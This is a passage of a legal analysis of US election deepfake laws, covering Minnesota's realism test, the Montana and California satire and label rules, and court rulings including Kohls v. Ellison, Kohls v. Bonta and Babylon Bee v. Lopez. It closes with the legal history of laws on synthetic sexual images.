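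That follows from the court's definition, but it gives satirists no protection beyond the realism test. If a reasonable person would believe a joke, it is not parody under this definition, whatever its author intended. As generated clips come to look like recordings, only a joke's content or the accompanying words can keep it outside the law's scope.

Absurd content can be enough to keep a fake outside a definition that depends on realism. Mary Franson, the Minnesota legislator who challenged the law with the video maker Christopher Kohls, had also shared a picture of Governor Tim Walz waving so hard that his forearms flew off. The judge was "quite confident" that no reasonable person would believe it. She relied on common knowledge that this doesn't happen rather than on flaws in the image, so a more realistic version would not have changed her conclusion.

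### Parody that first looks real

In a 2022 brief to the Supreme Court in *Novak v. City of Parma*, the satirical newspaper The Onion explained why many parodies are harder to classify. Anthony Novak had created a Facebook page in 2016 that copied the name and picture of the police department in Parma, Ohio. One post advertised jobs at the department and discouraged minorities from applying. Police arrested Novak under a state law against using a computer to disrupt police work. He spent four days in jail, and a jury later acquitted him. He sued, but a federal appeals court ruled that the officers had qualified immunity, which protects officials from damages unless they violate clearly established rights.

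The Onion argued in its brief that parody works by imitating its target so closely that readers are briefly taken in, until the content exposes the joke, and that a warning at the top would spoil this. The brief used this technique, opening like an ordinary legal document and then claiming that The Onion had 4.3 trillion daily readers. The Onion also argued that a reasonable reader does not need a label, even though some real readers miss the joke. In 2012, for example, the website of China's *People's Daily* reported as news that The Onion had named Kim Jong-un the sexiest man alive.

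The Supreme Court declined to hear Novak's case in February 2023, so it never ruled on the argument. The difficulty for deepfake laws is deciding when to measure a viewer's belief. If a few seconds of belief are enough, a realism test covers the kind of parody The Onion described. If the court instead asks what a reasonable person believes after watching the whole clip, the test excludes parody whose content reveals the joke. Minnesota's definition does not specify which standard applies.

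Judging the whole clip is fairer to the satirist, who meant it to be watched to the end. But someone scrolling on a phone may hear ten seconds of a familiar voice and leave before the absurd line that reveals the parody. Putting that line first would protect more viewers but weaken the joke.

Novak's case also suggests that someone who removes the clues that would expose a joke has a weaker claim that reasonable viewers would have understood it. He deleted comments pointing out that his page was fake, and when the real department posted a warning about the page, he copied the warning onto it. The appeals court thought officers could reasonably doubt that the Constitution protected those acts.

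### *Kohls v. Ellison*

In July 2024, Kohls posted his mock Kamala Harris advertisement labelled as parody, and Franson reposted a copy without the label. They sued in September and asked the court to block Minnesota's law while the case went on.

A federal court will hear a challenge to a law only from someone the law injures, a requirement called standing. People who sue before being prosecuted must show that they plan to say something the law covers and that prosecution is a credible threat. Kohls therefore had to argue that the law might treat his videos as convincing fakes, although he calls them parody. The state, disputing his standing, had to argue that no reasonable person would believe the Harris video even without a label.

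On 9 February 2026 a three-judge panel of the federal appeals court for the Eighth Circuit, which covers Minnesota, held that Kohls lacked standing. Colloton wrote for the panel that Kohls, by labelling his videos as parody, tells viewers that they cannot reasonably take their statements as fact. The labelled videos therefore "are not deep fakes under the statute".

Kohls also said he had posted videos without labels, but he offered no evidence of any. Finally, he argued that the law would discourage people from sharing his work and cost him income. He had no evidence of this either, and the record showed that people had retweeted the Harris video more than 240,000 times.

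Franson did have standing, because a reasonable person could believe the copy she shared. The state's own expert had testified that users often cannot tell whether deepfakes are real, and nothing showed that Kohls's videos were clearly unrealistic. The panel also relied on evidence that Governor Gavin Newsom and Senator Amy Klobuchar had found the video realistic. That evidence is weak, because they objected that the video would mislead other people, not that it had fooled them. The district court had also said that a statement too implausible to believe in print can become much more persuasive in a deepfake. If other courts accept this, an unlabelled deepfake parody will need to be much more absurd than a written one to stay outside the law.

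Franson still lost, because she had waited too long to ask for an emergency order. The legislature passed the law in May 2023, with her vote, and she did not ask the court to block it until October 2024. She argued that the delay should count only from July 2024, when amendments took effect, but the panel replied that these had not changed the basic ban. She also argued that 2023 had no federal elections, but it did have state and local ones, and she had said without qualification that she shared such videos. The panel accepted that losing free-speech rights even briefly is an irreparable harm, but held that anyone seeking an emergency order must still act with reasonable diligence.

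The panel did not decide whether the law is constitutional. Kohls can still present new evidence of standing, and Franson can still seek a permanent order.

In March both asked all the court's active judges to rehear the appeal. The Hamilton Lincoln Law Institute's *Petition for Rehearing En Banc* (2026) argued that the panel had invented an exception the legislature never wrote, because the definition depends on how realistic a recording is and a written label beside a video does not change that. It also objected that the panel had asked whether the law actually covered Kohls's videos, when Supreme Court precedent required only that it arguably did.

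The second objection is stronger. Minnesota's definition allows both readings of a label, which is normally enough to make it arguable whether the law covers a labeled clip. But the petition's reading is harsh, because it would make posting a clip a crime even with a large warning beside it.

In April 2026, the court refused to rehear the case and gave no reason, according to MediaPost's *Court Won't Revive Challenge To Minnesota Deep Fake Law*. The lawsuit continues, but the Hamilton Lincoln Law Institute reports that it is on hold for possible coordination with a challenge to the same law by the social media company X Corp. Minnesota's attorney general wants a judge to dismiss X's case, arguing that the company has not shown a credible threat of prosecution, according to Law360's *Minn. AG Says X Lacks Standing To Challenge Deepfake Law*.

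Under the rulings, the same file can fall outside the law on Kohls's page and arguably within it on Franson's. Someone who shares a joke with the same intent as its maker can take on a legal risk that the maker does not have if the shared copy no longer has its title.

The reverse problem is a label added in bad faith. Suppose a strategist posts a convincing clip of the mayor closing the hospital, titles it "PARODY", and expects supporters to download it and repost it without the title. On the panel's reasoning, the strategist's own post may not be a deep fake. A prosecutor could argue that nothing in the clip is a joke and that viewers would ignore the title, but the panel treated the label as decisive and did not discuss labels that people have reason to doubt.

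The ruling also does not fully protect Kohls. A federal court's reading of a state statute does not bind the state's own courts, so a Minnesota judge could still decide that only the recording matters.

### Exceptions in Montana and California

The Montana Legislature's *Use of deepfakes in election communications and electioneering communications* (2025) restricts certain paid or sponsored election messages within 60 days of the start of voting. It exempts "a deepfake that constitutes satire or parody" without requiring a label. Anyone else can avoid the ban by attaching a 22-word notice that artificial intelligence has significantly edited the media and that what it shows "falsely appears to be authentic or truthful". The Legislature's printed bill, *SB 25* (2025), also contains wording that would have exempted satire only with a disclaimer, but the codified law omits that condition.

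California moved in the opposite direction. The California State Assembly's *AB 2839* (April 2024) listed satire and parody among the bill's exemptions without mentioning a label. By the time the bill became law in September, the exemption applied only to satire carrying the notice "This ____ has been manipulated for purposes of satire or parody", with the blank filled by "image", "audio" or "video".

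An unconditional exception like Montana's depends on what kind of work a clip is, so it does not shrink as fakes improve. But someone has to decide what counts as satire, and this can take a long time even in easy cases. Dan Bartel, a former Montana legislator, and his political committee sent out mailers with AI-generated pictures of politicians wearing oversized pronoun buttons and of money flowing from a petrol pump. Opponents filed three complaints. The state's election regulator did not conclude that the images were satire until August 2026, the day before a court hearing in Bartel's lawsuit, according to *Montana Election Regulator Concedes HLLI Client’s AI Political Mailers Are Protected Satire* (2026), a press release from his lawyers at the Hamilton Lincoln Law Institute. The lawyers complained that the process had taken months.

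If pictures that outlandish can stay under review for months, a lifelike video with understated humour would probably take longer. The exception also gives people who have published a serious hoax a reason to call it satire once someone complains. A federal judge has since barred Montana from enforcing the law against Bartel and his committee (Lutey, 2026, *Federal court blocks Montana’s AI campaign ad law*).

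California stopped relying on the label alone. A June 2025 version of the amending bill, analysed by the California Senate Judiciary Committee, would have exempted satire that either carried the notice or that a reasonable person would understand as satire. In August 2025 a federal judge struck down AB 2839, partly because it compelled speech, according to Bloomberg Law's *California Parody Labels Law Nixed Because They ‘Kill the Joke’* (2025). The version that took effect in September 2026 includes the reasonable-person exemption.

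The table compares the three laws, using California's original 2024 text. It assumes that each item meets the other conditions, such as timing, payment and state of mind.

| Item | Minnesota | Montana | California, 2024 text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Absurd picture that nobody would believe, no label | Outside the definition | Exempt as satire | Outside the definition |
| Convincing satire, no label | Arguably covered | Exempt, if officials accept it as satire | Covered |
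| Convincing satire with "PARODY" in the title only | Outside the definition, according to the appeals court | Exempt, if officials accept it as satire | No exemption; might still fall outside the definition |
| Convincing satire with California's notice in the picture | Probably outside the definition | Exempt, if officials accept it as satire | Exempt |
| Copy of that satire with the notice cut off | Arguably covered | Depends on whether it is still satire when someone else posts it | Covered; knowingly republishing it without the notice is also banned |

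### Whether a label defeats the test or is a separate defence

In Minnesota, a label works if it stops a reasonable person from believing the clip is real. Any wording in any position could do this, and the prosecution has to prove that it did not. California's 2024 law had a separate exemption for clips that carried a notice with prescribed wording and format. Satirists who complied were exempt even if viewers ignored the notice. Using different words forfeited the exemption, even if every viewer understood them, and the satirist could then argue only that the clip no longer met the definition.

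The fixed form gives publishers more certainty. Kohls could not have known when he posted his video that judges would treat a word in its title as enough. The Minnesota approach adapts better to new formats, but publishers must predict how a court will judge a label's size, wording and position.

These exemptions also require "parody" to mean different things in different states. The Minnesota court held that parody is speech that nobody could reasonably take as fact. Under that reading, California's exemption would have covered almost nothing, because it applied only to "materially deceptive content", which by definition would falsely appear authentic to a reasonable person. Parody in California must therefore include jokes that look real or that people believe. Montana's phrase "a deepfake that constitutes satire" needs a similarly broad meaning unless the state's definition of a deepfake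 covers media that fools nobody.

Montana's notice states that the media "falsely appears to be authentic", but a viewer who reads and believes the notice will no longer think the media is authentic. The statement makes sense only if it refers to how the media looks without the notice.

### Size, duration and reposting

The California Legislature's *§ 20012* (2024) required the notice in visual media to be at least as large as the largest other text, and to stay on screen throughout a video. The size requirement was hard to meet in memes, which often consist of a picture and a few large words. If a satirical picture of the mayor has the caption "MAYOR RESIGNS" across its full width, the eleven-word notice takes about six lines at the same letter size and could cover most of the picture.

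Montana instead sets fixed minimums for people who use its notice. In a video, the notice must be clearly readable throughout and take up at least 4% of the picture's height. On an upright phone seven centimetres wide, a widescreen video is about four centimetres high, so 4% is less than two millimetres. Printed notices must be in bold type of at least 12 points, a size that is fine for a leaflet but unreadable on a billboard. The June 2025 version of California's amending bill would have dealt with this by setting different sizes for videos, mailers and large signs, and it also specified a standard typeface.

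Disclaimers are even harder to fit into audio parody, because a listener cannot take in a notice and a joke at once. Montana requires a spoken notice of at least eight seconds at the beginning or end, which is more than half of a fifteen-second advertisement. California required a notice at the beginning and end and, in recordings longer than two minutes, at intervals of no more than two minutes. A five-minute recording would need at least four notices, but a thirty-second extract from between two of them would contain none.

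Where a label sits affects how well it survives copying. A title or caption belongs to the page, so it disappears when someone downloads the video and posts it elsewhere. That is roughly what happened to the Harris video, which many people reposted without its label. The video received more than 100 million views, according to the Hamilton Lincoln Law Institute. A banner inside the picture survives a download, but anyone can crop it out if it runs along an edge. A banner across the middle is harder to remove, but it also spoils the joke the most.

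California's 2024 law forbade people to remove a required notice or knowingly republish the content without it. Breaking this rule counted as evidence that the person intended to distribute deceptive content. The rule would not apply to someone who shared an unlabelled copy without knowing that it had ever carried a notice, and as copies spread, fewer of the people sharing them would know. It also protected only the notice the statute prescribed, so removing an informal label such as Kohls's would not have broken it.

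### What labels change in viewers' minds

Laws that rely on disclaimers assume that a viewer who reads one will stop being misled. *Labeling AI-Generated Media Online* (Wittenberg, Epstein et al., 2025) tested this in two experiments with 7,579 Americans, who saw misleading AI-generated images. Some labels explained how the image had been made, and others warned that it could mislead. All reduced belief in the claims the images supported. But labels that mentioned only AI did little to change people's stated willingness to engage with the post, so a fake with such a label may spread nearly as readily as an unlabelled one, and may lose its label as people share it.

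A video can affect viewers' judgement even when they don't believe it is real. Clark and Lewandowsky (2026), in *The continued influence of AI-generated deepfake videos despite transparency warnings*, showed people a deepfake of someone confessing to a crime or other wrongdoing. Most participants relied on the confession even after being warned that the video was fake. This was true even of participants who said they believed the warning, although the study did not fully rule out other explanations.

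This is a serious problem for a definition that depends on belief. Voters might watch a labelled video of the mayor taking a bribe, know it is fake, and still come away thinking she is corrupt. On the Minnesota court's reasoning, the label takes the video outside the definition even though it did not prevent the harm.

But labeled content can influence people without deceiving them. *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (2025), by Gallegos, Shani and colleagues, reports an experiment with about 1,600 Americans who read AI-written arguments about public policies. Nearly all the participants who saw a label believed it, but the arguments persuaded them about as much as they persuaded people who saw no label. Being persuaded was not an error, since an argument can be good whoever wrote it. A fake confession is different because a confession is evidence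 only if the person really made it.

Satire falls between the two. A picture of a politician with money pouring out of a petrol pump can remind voters of a real vote to raise fuel taxes, which can reasonably influence them. A lifelike clip of the same politician accepting an envelope of cash suggests a crime that may never have happened. From the label "parody", viewers learn only that the scene is invented, not whether the accusation is true. None of these experiments tested parody labels, so they don't show whether viewers make that distinction.

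The wording of a label matters for the same reason. "AI-generated" describes how a clip was made, so it would also be true of an accurate re-enactment. Hawaii's disclaimer also tells viewers that the events did not occur.

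## Court challenges to election deepfake laws

Federal judges have ruled that election deepfake laws in California and Hawaii violate the First Amendment, partly because both laws pressured satirists to label their work. Both states argued that satirists were not at risk because a realism test already excluded satire. The judges rejected that argument, but neither held that a realism test is unconstitutional, and their main objections concerned other parts of the laws.

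### *Kohls v. Bonta*

Christopher Kohls sued California minutes after Governor Gavin Newsom signed AB 2839 on 17 September 2024, according to *Kohls v. Bonta* (2024), a case history by Kohls's lawyers at the Hamilton Lincoln Law Institute. Newsom had denounced Kohls's mock Harris advertisement and backed laws against such videos. The Babylon Bee and Kelly Chang Rickert, who also posts political humour, brought similar claims. Judge John Mendez blocked the law that October. In his final ruling on 29 August 2025, *Kohls v. Bonta* (U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of California, 2025), he held that AB 2839 violated the First Amendment and was unconstitutionally vague.

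Both sides agreed that the law had to pass at least strict scrutiny, because it restricted political speech based on its content. Mendez found that it also discriminated by viewpoint, because it banned fakes likely to harm a candidate's reputation or electoral prospects but not fakes likely to help them. A fake video of the mayor taking a bribe could therefore break the law, while an equally convincing one of her pulling a child from a fire could not. The law also treated speakers unequally. If they added a disclaimer, candidates could publish fakes of themselves and broadcasters could air fakes of anyone, but other people could use a disclaimer only for satire.

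The viewpoint finding mattered because California had asked Mendez to weigh the law's constitutional applications, such as those to defamatory fakes, against its unconstitutional ones, as the Supreme Court required for facial challenges in *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024). Mendez replied that a law that discriminates by viewpoint is unconstitutional whatever the comparison shows, and that the unconstitutional applications would regularly outweigh the others anyway. A legislature could avoid the viewpoint problem by banning flattering fakes too, but the law would then restrict more speech. California's September 2026 text may cover flattering fakes, since it applies to fakes that are material to voters' decisions.

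Mendez thought AB 2839 was too different from defamation law to be defended by comparison with it, even though defamation law also punishes only damaging falsehoods and few people would call it biased towards praise. AB 2839 required only that harm be "reasonably likely", and it counted harm to a candidate's electoral prospects as well as to reputation. The law also let anyone who received a fake sue, and seek damages even from someone who had only reposted it. Mendez saw a real risk of malicious lawsuits. The Electronic Privacy Information Center, which filed a brief supporting the state, conceded that the law "sweeps more broadly" than laws against impersonating officials or misusing someone's likeness.

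Mendez accepted that California had a compelling interest in protecting elections and that deepfakes threatened them. He cited the fake Biden robocall and research suggesting that deepfakes can confuse voters or discourage them from voting. But the state also had to prove that less restrictive measures would fail, and he found no sign that it had explored any. Candidates could already sue for defamation, invasion of privacy or copyright infringement. The state could pay for public education, and anyone could publish a correction. Mendez also suggested narrower bans, such as one on lies about when and where to vote.

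### The words "falsely appear"

California argued that the law did not apply to the plaintiffs, because parody does not purport to be "an authentic record". Mendez disagreed, partly because ordinary people had mistaken the plaintiffs' videos for real ones. He also pointed out that the videos used AI to reproduce politicians' voices, and that California had argued in 2024 that a voter could have thought the Harris video was real.

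Mendez then read the definition broadly, writing that a parody can break the law without fooling anyone and that content need only falsely appear authentic "in some respect". The first statement is correct, since the reasonable person is hypothetical and a clip can meet the definition before anyone has seen it. The second is harder to reconcile with the statute, whose test is whether the clip would appear to a reasonable person to be an authentic record of what it depicts. When Mendez quoted the definition here, he left out the reasonable person, and the words "in some respect" are his own.

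The difference matters for the Harris video because a listener might find the voice indistinguishable from hers but still realise, when it calls her "the ultimate diversity hire", that she never recorded the speech. The statute's wording allows a court to consider the words as well as the voice. Under Mendez's reading, the voice alone may be enough, in which case almost any competent voice clone would qualify, even with a ridiculous script. Mendez also had evidence that people had believed some of the videos, so he might have reached the same result on a narrower reading.

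His ruling on vagueness mainly concerned the phrases about electoral harm. He gave the example of a satirical video in which a candidate calls for open borders. Such a video might please the candidate's supporters and alienate other voters, so nobody could say in advance whether it was likely to harm the candidate's prospects. He had the same objection to the phrase about undermining confidence in an election, but he did not object to the phrase "reasonable person".

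At the hearing, however, Mendez asked the state's lawyer whether AB 2839 covered the Harris video, and the lawyer took no position. California had already argued in 2024 that a voter could take the video for real, and in 2025 that the plaintiffs' parody fell outside the definition. Mendez acknowledged that every law has marginal cases, but thought this one was too indeterminate because its scope was unclear even for the video at the centre of the lawsuit. He did not specify whether the uncertainty lay in the video's realism or in its effect on Harris's prospects. A future challenger could use this passage against a realism test, but Mendez did not rule that such a test is vague.

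### Compelled labels on satire

AB 2839 exempted satire that carried the state's notice. California compared that notice to the disclosures that campaign-finance laws require, which courts review less strictly than other compelled speech. Judge Mendez rejected the comparison. He thought that forcing words into a comic work interferes with the work itself, and that strict scrutiny applies even when the required words are factual. He relied on *Riley v. National Federation of the Blind* (1988), in which the Supreme Court struck down a rule making professional fundraisers tell potential donors how much of the money they raised had gone to charity.

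Mendez also said that a mandatory disclaimer would "kill the joke", and found that a notice of the required size would often fill the screen. A federal appeals court had earlier held that a health warning covering 20% of a soft-drink advertisement was too burdensome.

California offered to drop the size requirement and keep the rest. Mendez refused because the remaining rule would require labels on jokes but not on serious hoaxes. This odd result would arise only if the label rule survived without the ban, since the original law prohibited most serious hoaxes outright.

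The state's best answer was that few jokes needed the notice, because AB 2839 required it only for satire that met the definition. An obvious cartoon could go without one. Mendez replied that anyone making political satire with AI would feel compelled to add the notice to avoid risking a penalty. This argument gets stronger as generators improve, because a satirist can safely omit the notice only when she can easily tell that her picture looks fake. If her software produces photorealistic pictures by default, she has to guess how a judge would see them.

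The U.S. District Court for the District of Hawaii later quoted Mendez's remark about killing the joke and extended his reasoning to a state law that did not single out satire, since anyone could avoid liability by adding a disclaimer. Judge Shanlyn Park still treated the disclaimer as compelled speech because it would change the message and effect of the plaintiffs' posts. Her reasoning did not depend on the disclaimer's size, so a smaller one might fail too.

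Satire can survive a label, and these rulings do not imply otherwise. Kohls chose to put "PARODY" in his video's title and still reached a huge audience. He objected to the state deciding how he must label his work. A title, unlike a banner across the picture, also leaves the image unchanged.

### Whom the ruling protects

Although Mendez found the whole of AB 2839 unconstitutional, his order protects only "the named Plaintiffs" from enforcement. This probably reflects *Trump v. CASA*, in which the Supreme Court limited federal judges' power to protect people who have not sued. Another satirist could cite his reasoning, but other judges would not have to follow it.

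California appealed on 19 September 2025. The Hamilton Lincoln Law Institute describes 2026 briefs about a companion law, AB 2655, so the appeal may not challenge the AB 2839 ruling. The legislature has since rewritten AB 2839 to exempt satire that a reasonable person would recognise as satire, so such satire no longer needs a label. The exemption does not cover satire that would fool a reasonable person.

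### *Babylon Bee v. Lopez*

Hawaii's Act 191 applied for about nine months of every even-numbered year, from the first working day of February until the general election. Park ruled against it on 30 January 2026, three days before it was to take effect again.

Park rejected Hawaii's argument that nobody could reasonably believe self-described satire, but only when deciding whether the plaintiffs had standing, which required just an arguable reading of the law. She relied on the likeness in Dawn O'Brien's images of the governor and pointed out that the act had no express or implied exception for satire. In a footnote, she noted the plaintiffs' argument that satire draws its power from "proximity to the original", which is the quality a realism test measures.

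The state also asked her to limit "advertisement" to plain appeals to vote for or against someone. She refused because the statute defined the word more broadly. At the hearing, the state's lawyer conceded that O'Brien's images, taken out of context, could arguably be advertisements.

Hawaii's officials argued that the act did not cover the plaintiffs' posts, but they never promised not to prosecute the plaintiffs. Park took this as evidence of a credible threat of prosecution. The act also let candidates and groups representing voters sue on their own, merely by claiming that injury or deception was likely.

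Unlike California's law, Act 191 did not discriminate by viewpoint on its face, because it covered fakes that might change votes in any direction, including flattering ones. But Park expected it to be biased in practice, since a candidate who gains from a fake has no reason to sue over it. If she is right, covering favourable fakes cannot fully solve the viewpoint problem, at least while candidates decide which cases to bring.

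The Hawaii court accepted the state's interest in protecting elections, though on weaker evidence than California had offered. The record did not show that legislators had considered any actual deepfake that had damaged an election, or any less restrictive measure. The state did not deny that less restrictive measures existed, but it denied that they would work as well. Its election fraud law already banned knowingly false information about when, where and how to vote, and it offered no evidence that this and other existing laws were inadequate.

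### Overbreadth and vagueness in the Hawaii ruling

Park then found the act overbroad, following the two steps in *Moody*. She first determined what the law covered. It applied to media made with "digital technology", a term it did not define, and the plaintiffs argued that this could include the smallest edit. It also covered distribution "by any means", which the state's lawyer conceded included a private message seen by one person. Park noted that this person might not even vote in Hawaii. An advertisement could be any communication that supported or opposed a candidate, even if it identified the candidate only "by implication".

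Park then compared the act's unconstitutional applications with its constitutional ones. The act could lawfully apply to defamation and fraud, but it also covered satire, commentary and other political speech. She concluded that the unconstitutional applications would consistently outweigh the constitutional ones.

This part of the ruling gives little information about how much the realism test narrowed the act. The definition would not cover brightening a photograph of the governor, which uses digital technology but does not make him appear to do something he never did. Park repeated the plaintiffs' point about minor edits without discussing the definition's conditions. She said she was considering only the arguments the parties had raised. The concession about private messages supports her conclusion better, because a joke between two friends does not threaten an election, however realistic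 it is.

Her vagueness ruling concerned the rule against recklessly disregarding a risk of harming candidates or changing votes, and undefined terms such as "digital technology". She did not describe the reasonable-viewer condition as vague. Her order bars the defendant officials from enforcing Act 191 and, unlike Mendez's, does not limit its protection to the plaintiffs. In *Regulating Political Deepfakes* (2026), the First Amendment scholar Clay Calvert called the decision an important victory for satirical commentary.

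A challenge to Montana's law succeeded even though the law unconditionally exempts satire. Judge Susan Watters ruled for Dan Bartel's political committee in September 2026, according to Hansen's *Federal judge says AI deepfake election law violates First Amendment*.

### Platforms and federal immunity

AB 2655 used the same definition of deceptive content as AB 2839 but placed the duties on online platforms with at least a million Californian users. These platforms had to let residents report fakes, answer each report within 36 hours, remove certain election fakes within 72 hours, and label some other fakes.

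Bloomberg Government's *Musk-Challenged California Anti-Deepfake Law Struck by Judge* (2025) reports that in August 2025 Mendez ruled against this law too, siding with the platforms and satirists who had challenged it. He based the ruling on Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, a 1996 federal law that prevents states from treating an online service as the publisher of what its users post. Because federal law displaced AB 2655, he did not decide whether AB 2655 also violated the First Amendment, and he did not need to interpret its realism test.

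On appeal, California argues that AB 2655 does not treat platforms as publishers, because publishers choose what to carry and the law gives platforms no choice. *Brief of Amici Curiae Foundation for Individual Rights and Expression and TechFreedom* (2026), which the two free-speech and technology groups filed in support of the challengers, calls this argument "chutzpah". The objection is a good one, because if California were right, a state could avoid Section 230 just by making removal compulsory. The challengers also defend the ruling on First Amendment grounds, so if the appeals court rejects Mendez's view of Section 230, the question of whether the shared definition is constitutional could come up again.

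FIRE and TechFreedom also object that AB 2655 restricts true speech. They cite a March 2026 report about a Republican advertisement that used a deepfake of the Texas Democrat James Talarico to attack him with his own words. AB 2655 covers fakes of candidates only when they show something the candidate did not do or say. The objection therefore depends on how closely a fake must match what the candidate did or said. For example, a fake video of a candidate reading aloud a sentence he wrote but never spoke would convey his opinion accurately while showing a reading that never happened.

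X also challenged Minnesota's law. Judge Laura Provinzino paused X's constitutional claims during the appeal in *Kohls v. Ellison* but let the company argue that Section 230 displaced the law, according to internetcases' *Court gives X opportunity to raise Section 230 claim in deepfake case* (2025). She later ruled that X lacked standing to make that argument, in a decision FindLaw dates to 2 December 2025.

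X had not shown that it ever shared deepfakes with the intent that Minnesota's law requires, and its lawyer admitted this, according to MediaPost's *Judge Narrows Musk's Challenge To Minnesota Deep Fake Law*. The company had said it largely leaves deepfakes to its users, who can add corrections. Provinzino did not rule on X's First Amendment claim, and Minnesota can still enforce the law. The intent requirement thus made the law harder for a platform to challenge, though it does little to protect satirists.

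### Whether corrections can keep up

The best argument for these laws is that a convincing fake can do its damage before anyone corrects it. California and Hawaii both relied on expert evidence that political deepfakes spread too fast for officials to counteract and are "sticky", meaning they stay in people's minds. If, on the evening before the vote, an opponent posts a fake video of the mayor closing the hospital, the mayor has only a few hours to deny it, and some people who saw the video will never see her denial.

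The courts answered that other people can correct a fake without government help. In California, the plaintiffs' expert pointed to Community Notes, which lets users of X attach corrections to posts, and to X's chatbot Grok, calling them "scalable solutions" already in use. Mendez found no substantial evidence that such alternatives would fail, but wide use of these tools does not show that corrections reach voters in time. The challengers in Hawaii had a better argument. Their expert cited studies in which crowd-sourced fact-checks reduced the spread of misinformation and people's engagement with it, although some voters would still be deceived.

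Both courts also decided these questions without a trial. Park stated the usual rule that a judge does not weigh the evidence at this stage, but then found counter-speech a viable alternative "despite the competing evidence", which looks like weighing it. Her conclusion is easier to defend because the state had to prove that alternatives would not work, and its legislature had apparently not considered any. A court could face a harder decision if another state studied how quickly corrections reach people who have seen a fake.

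The evidence for education has weakened more than the evidence for any other alternative to a ban. In the Hawaii case, experts for both sides agreed that media literacy helps people identify political deepfakes, and the state's expert objected mainly that it would cost more than a ban. Park replied that a state may not sacrifice speech for efficiency. But in the experiment by Geissler and colleagues, lessons on spotting AI images worked largely by making people more suspicious, and their benefit was no longer significant two weeks later. Teaching people to check sources may stay useful for longer than teaching them to spot flaws, but it has to reach voters who rarely look for a second source.

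Exposing a fake also may not undo its effect. In the experiment by Clark and Lewandowsky, most participants continued to rely on a deepfake confession after a warning that it was fake. This result, which the courts did not consider, suggests that counter-speech is a weaker remedy than they assumed. It also weakens the case for labels, including the disclaimers that Hawaii's law treated as a complete defence.

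Bans are also slow to enforce. A candidate needs time to find the publisher and persuade a judge, and by then strangers may have copied the clip. The Montana complaints about cartoonish mailers took months. A ban may do more to deter people than to stop a clip already in circulation. Deterrence works best on publishers who use their own names and have something to lose, as Kohls and the Babylon Bee do, and worst on anonymous accounts and people abroad.

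It is also unclear how much damage election deepfakes have done. FIRE and TechFreedom argue that California has no evidence of an existing problem, and they cite a review of 78 election deepfakes from 2024 whose title says that political misinformation "is not an AI problem". Mendez, however, accepted that some deepfakes had deceived voters. A review of fakes from 2024 is also limited evidence about the risk in 2026, because the best generators now produce clips that viewers struggle to tell from recordings.

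The courts ruled correctly on these two statutes. A law that lets any recipient sue over a likely loss of votes, or that covers a private message to one person, restricts far more speech than the threat of a fast-moving hoax can justify. The courts' confidence in fact-checking and education is less well founded, and a state with a narrower law and better evidence could reasonably ask another court to reconsider it.

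### How the courts have read the realism test

The rulings disagree about realism partly because the question came up at different points in each case.

| Case | Why realism mattered | How the court read the test |
|---|---|---|
| *Kohls v. Ellison*, appeal | Whether Kohls could sue | A parody label kept his videos outside the definition |
| *Kohls v. Bonta*, AB 2839 | Whether the law covered the plaintiffs' satire | A cloned voice could make satire "falsely appear" authentic, and nobody had to be fooled |
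| *Babylon Bee v. Lopez* | Whether the plaintiffs could sue | Lifelike images arguably met the test, even as satire |
| AB 2655 ruling | It did not | No interpretation |
| *X Corp. v. Ellison*, December 2025 | It did not | No interpretation |

If a law is read narrowly enough to exclude satire, a satirist cannot be prosecuted under it, but he also cannot sue to challenge it. If it is read broadly enough to cover his work, he can sue, and he has a strong argument that the law restricts too much. States therefore have good reason to argue that the test excludes satire, as all three did.

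As generators improve, these readings will differ more in what they cover. If a lifelike face or voice is enough to meet a realism test, the test will cover most satire made with AI, and a court will find the law harder to uphold each year even though its text has not changed. If the script and the label also count, an absurd or clearly marked clip stays outside the definition however realistic it looks. The law then has a better chance of surviving a challenge, but a hoaxer can try to evade it by adding a label that few people will notice.

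No court in these cases had to apply the realism test to a disputed clip after hearing evidence about what reasonable viewers would believe. No plaintiff asked to publish a serious forgery, such as an unlabelled video of a candidate confessing to a crime she did not commit. The judges considered such fakes only as part of what the laws might cover, so they left open whether a narrower statute could use a realism test to ban them.

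## Sexual images: where realism and harm come apart

A fake of a candidate misleads voters only if they believe it, so a realism test in an election law comes close to testing for harm. But a synthetic sexual image can hurt the person it shows even when everyone who sees it knows that software made it. Most American laws on such images still use realism tests. The key word in the federal test is "indistinguishable", which Congress had already used in a 2003 child-protection law to solve a problem of proof.

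### From "appears to be" to "indistinguishable"

In *New York v. Ferber* (1982) the Supreme Court let states ban sexual images of children even when the images were not legally obscene. It reasoned mainly that producing the images requires abusing a child and that circulating them adds to the injury. In 1996 Congress extended the federal ban to any image that "appears to be" of a minor, including one made entirely by computer. The Free Speech Coalition, a trade association for the adult-entertainment industry, challenged the new wording.

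The Supreme Court struck down the 1996 wording in *Ashcroft v. Free Speech Coalition* (2002). Justice Anthony Kennedy wrote for the majority that *Ferber* depended on the abuse involved in making the images, and that an image generated without a child records no crime. The wording also had no exception for serious work, so it could have covered a film of *Romeo and Juliet* in which adults played the teenage lovers.

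Government lawyers also argued that if computer images became good enough, people caught with photographs of real abuse could claim that the photographs were synthetic, and prosecutors might be unable to prove otherwise. Kennedy replied that the government may not suppress lawful speech to suppress unlawful speech. Justice Clarence Thomas agreed with the result but thought the answer might change if defendants began to escape conviction this way.

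Congress took up the practical argument in the PROTECT Act of 2003, which replaced "appears to be" with "indistinguishable from" for computer images. An image meets that standard if an ordinary person would conclude that it shows an actual minor. The definition excludes drawings, cartoons, sculptures and paintings. This exclusion addressed the Court's concern about art without making prosecution much harder, because nobody can pass off a photograph of real abuse as a drawing. Most defendants have a defence if they can prove that nobody used an actual child to make the image.

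The 2003 definition of "indistinguishable" depends on what an ordinary viewer would conclude, so it is a test of belief, despite the word. The TAKE IT DOWN Act uses the same word without that definition. In 2003 Congress was worried that realistic fakes would let people who had real images claim they were fake, which is a version of the liar's dividend, and was not trying to measure how much a fake hurts the person it shows.

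Since the defence protects many wholly synthetic images, prosecutors have turned to obscenity law, which does not depend on realism. Another part of the 2003 act covers any kind of obscene depiction of a minor, including drawings, whether or not the child exists. Prosecutors usually rely on the test from *Miller v. California* (1973), under which the work as a whole must appeal to a prurient interest by community standards, show sexual conduct in a patently offensive way, and lack serious literary, artistic, political or scientific value. In *United States v. Whorley* (2008), a federal appeals court upheld convictions under the 2003 provision that involved cartoons.

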